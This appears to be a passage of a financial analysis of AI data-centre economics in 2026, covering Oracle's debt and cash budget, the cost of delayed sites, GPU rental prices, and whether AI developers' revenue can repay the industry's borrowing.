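### Old debt still has to be repaid

Oracle's $20 billion cap excludes the refinancing of old debt. That is reasonable, because replacing one bond with another doesn't increase what a company owes. But a company that isn't adding debt can still run out of cash if it can't refinance the debt it has. Oracle may therefore still need to sell bonds before 2030, even though it says it is fully funded.

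Ehsan puts Oracle's total debt at $169 billion. Oracle repaid $15.8 billion in fiscal 2025 and $6.9 billion in fiscal 2026. If repayments continue at the average of those two years, about $40 billion will fall due between December 2026 and May 2030, which is twice the cap. This is a rough estimate, because the actual amount depends on when each bond matures.

Lenders charge Oracle much more than they did in early 2026. The table compares the notes Oracle sold in November with notes of similar length it sold in February. Spreads are in hundredths of a percentage point.

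| Notes due | Amount | Interest rate | Spread in November | Spread in February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | $2bn | 7.000% | 240 | 95 |
| 2031 | $1.75bn | 7.450% | 275 | 115 |
| 2033 | $2.25bn | 7.850% | 305 | 130 |
| 2037 | $2.5bn | 8.000% | 310 | 145 |
| 2046 | $1.5bn | 8.650% | 335 | 170 |

Oracle will pay about $780 million a year in interest on these notes, an average rate of 7.8%. The wider spreads account for around $160 million of that. The neocloud IREN borrows at about 7.1% for its Microsoft site, where lenders rely on Microsoft's promise to pay. Oracle's noteholders are relying on Oracle, and partly on OpenAI.

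Oracle can afford an extra $160 million. Refinancing will cost more because it applies these rates to debt issued when rates were lower. Assuming the $40 billion of old debt carries 4% interest, replacing it at 7.8% would add about $1.5 billion a year in interest by 2030. That would be unwelcome but manageable for a company aiming for $30 billion of free cash flow.

Losing its investment-grade rating would be more serious for Oracle, because many bond funds would have to stop buying its debt. In February, Oracle said it wanted to keep "a solid investment-grade balance sheet". In July, S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB-, one notch above junk. Moody's and Fitch each rate it a notch higher, though Moody's has a negative outlook. The main bond indices generally use the middle of the three ratings, so another cut from S&P alone wouldn't make most funds sell.

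The best outside support for Oracle's claim comes from Fitch, which affirmed Oracle's rating when the company announced the November sale and said it didn't expect Oracle to raise much more capital over the period the rating covers. Fitch had reason to check carefully, since it would lose credibility if Oracle sought another $20 billion within a few months. S&P also has a stable outlook on Oracle, so it apparently doesn't expect to downgrade the company again soon. Oracle sold $10 billion of notes while investors were nervous, so refinancing seems likely to remain possible, though expensive.

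### What a six-month delay would do

Oracle hasn't published a cash budget with its claim, but its results and forecasts are enough to make a rough one. The table covers June 2026 through November 2027, ending just before free cash flow is due to turn positive.

Oracle expects revenue of at least $90 billion in fiscal 2027. Revenue was $19.3 billion in the first quarter, so it has to rise by about $2.1 billion each quarter to reach that total. The budget assumes that revenue rises at that rate until November 2027, that 70% of the extra revenue remains after electricity, staff and rent, and that ordinary operating cash flow starts from the $10.5 billion a quarter estimated above.

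Oracle forecast $70 billion of its own capital expenditure for fiscal 2027, plus $20–25 billion that customers will repay. The budget continues at the same rate for the following six months.

| June 2026 to November 2027 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash at the start | 31 |
| Shares and notes sold since then | 40 |
| Operating cash flow, June to August 2026 | 23 |
| Operating cash flow, September 2026 to November 2027 | 75 |
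| Capital expenditure | −135 to −143 |
| Dividends | −10 |
| Cash left at the end | 16 to 24 |

On these assumptions, Oracle's claim holds up. The company reaches December 2027 with $16–24 billion in hand, and any further prepayments and supplier credit, which the budget leaves out, would add to that. The budget also assumes that Oracle can refinance all its old debt.

Now suppose every new site opens six months late, starting in December 2026. The racks have arrived, but faults in the power supply and cooling keep customers from using them. Revenue stays flat for two quarters and then starts growing again.

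| Quarter | Planned revenue | Revenue after the delay | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 to February 2027 | $23.5bn | $21.4bn | $2.1bn |
| March to May 2027 | $25.6bn | $21.4bn | $4.2bn |
| June to August 2027 | $27.7bn | $23.5bn | $4.2bn |
| September to November 2027 | $29.8bn | $25.6bn | $4.2bn |

By the end of November 2027, Oracle would have missed about $15 billion in revenue. It would save some money on electricity but still owe rent on the buildings its landlords had finished, so its cash would fall by nearly as much as its revenue. Its reserve would drop to between $1 billion and $9 billion. Oracle would probably survive, but it would have uncomfortably little cash for a company that normally keeps over $10 billion in the bank.

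The delay would also cause Oracle to miss its targets. If its revenue stayed two quarters behind plan and its costs didn't change, its free cash flow in fiscal 2029 would be around $13 billion instead of $30 billion. The shortfall would probably be larger, because Oracle's revenue is likely to be growing faster by then. In June, Oracle said it expected to earn about $77 billion of its contracted revenue over the next 12 months and $217 billion in the two years after that, according to The Star's *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates, raising worries over growing debt* (2026).

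Oracle could absorb a delay at one site much more easily. If a gigawatt at Shackelford brings in $13 billion a year, opening it six months late would delay less than $7 billion in revenue. Oracle could cover that from the reserve without raising more money.

Overspending may be a bigger danger than delays. Oracle's capital expenditure was about $28 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2027, well above the pace of its forecast for the year. At that rate, it would be roughly $12 billion short by the end of November 2027 even without any delay. Some of the extra spending would presumably come with more prepayments, as it did in the first quarter, but Oracle would then depend on customers to keep paying early.

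If Oracle learned of a delay soon enough, it could buy fewer chips. The computing equipment for 850 megawatts costs about $23 billion at Bernstein's price, so putting off one quarter's deliveries by a few months would save more cash in the meantime than the delay had cost. Oracle can do this at a site such as Jupiter, where the land is still in dispute, but not at Shackelford if the racks have already arrived.

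Oracle could also stop paying dividends, which cost about $6.5 billion a year, or ask its suppliers for longer credit. That may be why it is keeping those private discussions open, though buyers of this much equipment negotiate with suppliers all the time.

As a last resort, Oracle could break its promise and raise more money. Its agreement not to sell more shares lasts 60 days, until the beginning of January 2027. At the 2 December price of $107, raising $10 billion would take about 93 million new shares, increasing the total by 3%. Shareholders would be angry, having heard so recently that November's sale was the last.

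## Whether demand could repay the extra borrowing

A company that can't pay its bills may only be short of cash, in which case its data centre will eventually earn more than it cost, and a lender can make money by waiting. But if the data centre was a bad investment that will never earn back its cost, waiting just adds interest. Musk warned of a cash shortage but didn't discuss whether customers will pay enough to make the data centres worth building.

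### How a cash shortage becomes a bad investment

A late site can go from a good investment to a bad one if its owner has to refinance at a much higher rate. The one-gigawatt site from the earlier examples costs $39.5 billion to build at Bernstein's prices and $2 billion a year to run. In this example, the owner borrows the full $39.5 billion and repays the part spent on computing equipment over six years and the rest over 20. If the site opens six months late, the owner also borrows enough to cover interest and other bills until then, and repays that over six years.

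The table shows how much revenue the site needs each year to break even.

| | Borrows at 9% | Borrows at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Opens on time | $9.4bn | $11.1bn |
| Opens six months late | $9.9bn | $12.1bn |

The site brings in $11.7 billion a year at the average price in Nscale's contracts. The delay alone does little harm, because an owner who still pays lenders 9% needs only another $0.5 billion a year. But if the delay leads lenders to charge 15%, the owner needs more than its customer pays, and the site becomes a bad investment even though the customer wants the computing as much as before.

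Some borrowers do pay 15%. 李, in *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析*, covers a 23 October panel that discussed a company building a cluster for Anthropic. The company had sold bonds with a 12% coupon at 95% of face value, which gave investors about 15%. Few owners would pay that much on the entire cost of a site, and CoreWeave's December loan for its Meta contract was far cheaper. But the example is generous in assuming that the chips earn the same rent for six years.

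A default can quickly cut off the income the owner needs to repay its lenders. They may sell the chips for whatever they can get, and the customer may cancel.

### Chollet's evidence

Chollet gave four reasons for his view that demand is strong. According to 东方财富网, he wrote that GPU rents were still rising, that memory makers had effectively sold their output through to 2029, that the computing used to train leading models was doubling about every five months, and that inference earned margins of 70–85%.

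Rents had stopped rising by the time he posted on 21 November. Ornn, which tracks actual rental deals, recorded earlier peaks in rents for three of Nvidia's main chips (SpaceX资讯, 2026, *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*).

| Chip | Peak | Rent per GPU-hour around 23 November | Fall from peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | Mid-October | $10.87 | 24% |
| B200 | 8 November | $9.07 | 8.8% |
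| H200 (older) | 11 November | $6.53 | 16% |

Chollet was right about the autumn as a whole. Michael Parekh reports that B200 rents were still 48% higher than in late August. The market steadied a little after his post. In the week to 28 November, B200 rents rose 4.7% while B300 rents fell another 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

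SpaceX was among the companies cutting prices. 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) reports, citing SemiAnalysis research, that SpaceX cut rents on small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by as much as 35%. Small customers now pay $10 to $12 an hour per GPU, down from $15 to $15.50. The new rate is about what Anthropic and Google pay. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s.

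Contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and the related GB300 fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts, according to SemiAnalysis figures reported in 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to new supply rather than weak demand. For most of 2026, nearly all new chips went straight into five-year contracts, so customers who wanted shorter ones competed for very few. More short-term capacity is now becoming available. Nvidia is helping partners bring more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts that it plans to rent out for short periods, and new American export rules have left about 300 megawatts without its former overseas tenants.

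The explanation is plausible, but it is hard to tell from a fall in price whether supply has grown or customers have lost interest. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply" that is testing the assumption that demand is insatiable.

Short-term rents are also far above what most owners earn. CoreWeave's prices for contracts of three to six months could drop by two-thirds and still roughly match Nscale's average. Owners who borrowed on the assumption that the high prices would last are most at risk.

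The memory bookings are much further removed from AI users. The October panel supported the claim of a shortage. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein said that high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, takes three to four times as many silicon wafers as ordinary memory of the same capacity. 李 adds that memory makers reportedly earn gross margins of 88–90%. But the buyers are mostly filling orders from cloud companies, many of which pay with borrowed money, so a full order book shows how much equipment the industry intends to buy. If demand from users disappoints, the buyers will still be committed to taking the memory, and the panel thought new factories could end the shortage after 2028 anyway.

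Doubling every five months means that training computation grows more than fivefold a year. That is believable, since Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it was growing four- to fivefold a year. But of the four, it is the weakest evidence that anyone can repay a loan, because AI developers spend money on training before they know whether users will pay for the result.

Inference margins are the closest measure of final demand, because developers earn them only when somebody pays to use a model. *SemiAnalysis最新访谈*, by 张, reports that Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in the summer that Anthropic's gross margin was above 70%. That figure supports the low end of Chollet's range, but only for one very successful company.

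Gross margin leaves out the cost of training the next model, so a developer can make a healthy profit on every answer it sells and still lose money overall. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter.

Falling prices also threaten margins. A developer that spends 25 cents on computing for every dollar of sales has a margin of 75%. If its price falls 39% and its costs don't, the margin drops to 59%. The average price of using a model fell by roughly that percentage in November, although some of the fall may come from customers moving to smaller models that also cost less to run.

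Two of Chollet's good signs work against each other. Higher GPU rents benefit the companies that own the chips but raise the cost of inference for the developers that rent them. Parekh notes that Anthropic's prices fell 49% between late August and late November, while B200 rents rose 48%. A developer facing both changes has to get far more work out of each chip to keep its margin.

### What users pay

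Developers usually charge businesses by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Paid token use rose 79% from October to November, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Because prices fell so much, spending rose only 8%, after a 40% rise in October. Growth of 40% a month was never going to last, and 8% a month would still multiply spending by two and a half in a year. (The figures came out on 26 November, so they can't cover the whole month.)

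SemiAnalysis, which has about 90 employees, is an example of how quickly one customer's AI spending can grow. In November 2025, it was spending less than $100,000 a year on AI. By the following summer, its annual rate was $11 million, or about $120,000 per employee. Patel said AI made up more than a third of what the firm spent on staff and AI together. SemiAnalysis pays for this out of its own sales, so it counts as final demand. But it is not a typical customer, because it sells research on the AI boom.

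Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter, 1.7 times OpenAI's, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). That puts OpenAI at about $10 billion. Anthropic's annual rate was therefore about $68 billion, up from a little over $50 billion when Patel spoke in the summer. Patel also said Anthropic had positive free cash flow in the second quarter, so its customers were covering its costs, including computing rent.

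OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% between the second and third quarters, but then stalled. At the end of November, its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its own target, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. In October, the company had reportedly expected to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year. Insiders blame the slowdown on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November. OpenAI says its advertising business is growing fast and that its annualized revenue from business customers doubled in the third quarter.

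These annual rates are rough. Forlini explains that companies usually take revenue from a short period and extend it over a year, and OpenAI wouldn't say how it calculates its own rate. Two flat months are also too few to tell a bad product launch from a lasting slowdown.

OpenAI's customers may have moved to Anthropic or Google. If so, the industry as a whole has lost nothing, because those customers still need computing. But the companies that built data centres for OpenAI could lose a great deal, and Oracle relies heavily on OpenAI.

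OpenAI has promised to spend about $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026). Spread evenly over four years, that is nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its current revenue. But OpenAI had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September, and expects to use up $45 billion in all of 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. It could get through 2027 without new investors and still have about $80 billion left.

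OpenAI will eventually need more money from investors. If its July projections still hold, it would use around $190 billion in cash from 2028 to 2030 and run out in early 2029. Investors are already hesitating. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by 6 November.

### Revenue against spending

Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $108 billion. The industry is spending nearly $1 trillion in 2026. Comparing the two figures makes the industry's finances look worse than they are, because a data centre bought in one year earns money for many years.

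A trillion dollars buys about 25 one-gigawatt sites, which at 9% interest need about $235 billion a year in rent to break even. If AI developers spent half their revenue on computing, which is only a guess, their users would have to pay them $470 billion a year to support 2026's construction alone.

Revenue of $470 billion a year would be more than four times what Anthropic and OpenAI earn now. If their revenue grew by 8% a month, it would reach that level in about March 2028. If spending rises to $1.5 trillion, the sites built in 2027 would by then need roughly another $350 billion a year in rent.

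The two developers don't have to pay for everything. Google and Meta use many of their chips to improve search and advertising, and the cloud companies rent to thousands of other businesses. Nobody publishes a total for AI revenue, and adding up the companies' own figures would count some of it twice. When a user pays Anthropic and Anthropic pays Amazon, both companies report revenue, but only the user's payment is new money for the industry.

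Debt payments are a smaller burden than equipment costs. The Federal Reserve estimated that public debt for AI computing exceeded $1.1 trillion in October, according to 东方财富网. At an assumed 6% rate, the interest would be $66 billion a year. Hyperscalers owe much of the debt and can cover the payments with money from their other businesses.

The extra borrowing that Musk predicted would add little to the cost of the data centres. If delays tied up $200 billion for a year at 9%, the interest would be $18 billion. Owners could repay the $200 billion with long-term loans once their sites opened, as they had already planned. Demand strong enough to cover the cost of the data centres would therefore very likely cover a few months' delay as well, provided the owners could refinance at a reasonable rate. Without that demand, the owners would be unable to cover their costs even if the sites opened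 on time.

### Is needing outside money a bad sign?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, reads the warning as a sign that the industry can't continue without immense outside funding. He is largely right on the facts. The four largest cloud companies together spent more than they took in during the third quarter, neoclouds borrow most of what they spend, and OpenAI loses more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue.

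The opposing view is that a fast-growing industry normally needs outside money, because it has to build before it can sell. Amazon, founded in 1994, borrowed more than $2 billion before making its first annual profit in 2003. Investors who funded only companies that could already pay for themselves would have missed out on Amazon.

American telecoms companies also raised money ahead of revenue in the late 1990s. Internet traffic eventually filled much of the fibre they laid, but too late for WorldCom and Global Crossing, which had gone bankrupt by 2002 with heavy losses for their lenders. A need for outside money is therefore consistent with both success and failure, so Marcus's observation doesn't show which one AI is heading for.

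The finances of late sites after they open would be much better evidence. If a site opens six months late but then collects the expected rent and replaces its short-term loan, its owner was only short of cash, whereas a site that works properly and still can't cover its payments was a bad investment. Many sites will reach this point in 2027 and 2028.

The price at which customers renew old contracts would also help. CoreWeave's three-year renewal for A100 chips from 2020 is encouraging, because lenders usually assume that chips of that age are worth little. A less encouraging example is the 50,000 H200s that Anthropic is giving up, which SpaceX is offering from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate in late November. If customers rent them quickly at that price, older equipment is still earning good money, but if the chips go unused, owners who planned on six years of rent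 have a serious problem.

It would also help to know how much of the AI companies' data center rent comes from sales and how much from investors. Anthropic appears to pay mostly from sales, while OpenAI also needs its investors' money. Because both companies pay on time, their landlords can't see this difference until the investors stop funding them.

### What late sites do to rents

A delay at one data centre can raise its competitors' income. Suppose customers will spend $117 billion a year on computing, whatever the price, and ten identical sites each earn $11.7 billion of it. If two of them open late, the other eight earn $14.6 billion each, 25% more. The industry's total income doesn't change, but the owners of the two late sites get none of it.

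In practice, fewer owners would benefit. A neocloud with a five-year contract can't raise its customer's price when a rival's cooling fails. The gains would go to owners with spare chips or short contracts, such as SpaceX. Parekh reports that either side can end SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic, Google and others with 90 days' notice. SpaceX can therefore raise its prices quickly during a shortage, but its tenants can leave as quickly when the shortage ends.

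On 28 November, Musk wrote that rental prices were falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer and rising for some tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). He rents out both kinds, so he has a reason to tell investors that the expensive kind is doing well. But the claim makes sense, because large clusters are the hardest to bring into operation.

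Musk's own search for chips to rent is better evidence that delays make working chips valuable. 华尔街见闻 reports that SpaceX urgently wants to rent GB300s to run its Grok model for users, so that it can keep the unrented part of its Colossus 2 data centre for training. Musk will consider only chips that already have power and are running, even though buyers can now reserve 20,000 GB300s from February 2027.

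The high rents won't last if many late sites open together. JPMorgan estimated in June that suppliers would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, after 16.3 million in 2026 and 10.1 million in 2025, according to Parekh. The forecast behind Musk's 15 GW claim implied that abnormal delays would hold up about a fifth of the 2027 chips, or 4.7 million. If all the other chips were running and the delayed ones started at once in early 2028, the number of working chips from those three years would rise by about 10%. If customers' total spending stayed fixed, as in the example, rents would fall by about 9%.

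If demand grew by 8% a month and no other chips arrived, it could absorb the extra chips in five or six weeks. But JPMorgan's figures imply that the normal supply of chips will grow by about 5% a month in 2027. If that continued into 2028, absorbing the extra chips would take about four months, and longer after accounting for new chips doing more work than old ones. If demand stopped growing, rents would keep falling with every new delivery.

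Rents may also fall before the late sites open. SemiAnalysis attributes November's 10% drop to new supply, most of which won't arrive until 2027. Customers who know that more chips are coming can wait or bargain, and lenders can see the same prices.

This is bad timing for the owner of a late site, who has to replace a construction loan just as everyone else's chips reach the market. A customer who signed before the delay and didn't cancel would protect the owner, but an owner that had lost its customer would have to accept the market price. If that price had started at Nscale's average, a 9% fall would reduce the site's annual revenue from $11.7 billion to $10.6 billion. The owner could still break even if the site opened six months late and its loans carried 9% interest. At 15% interest, it would lose money even if the site had opened on time.
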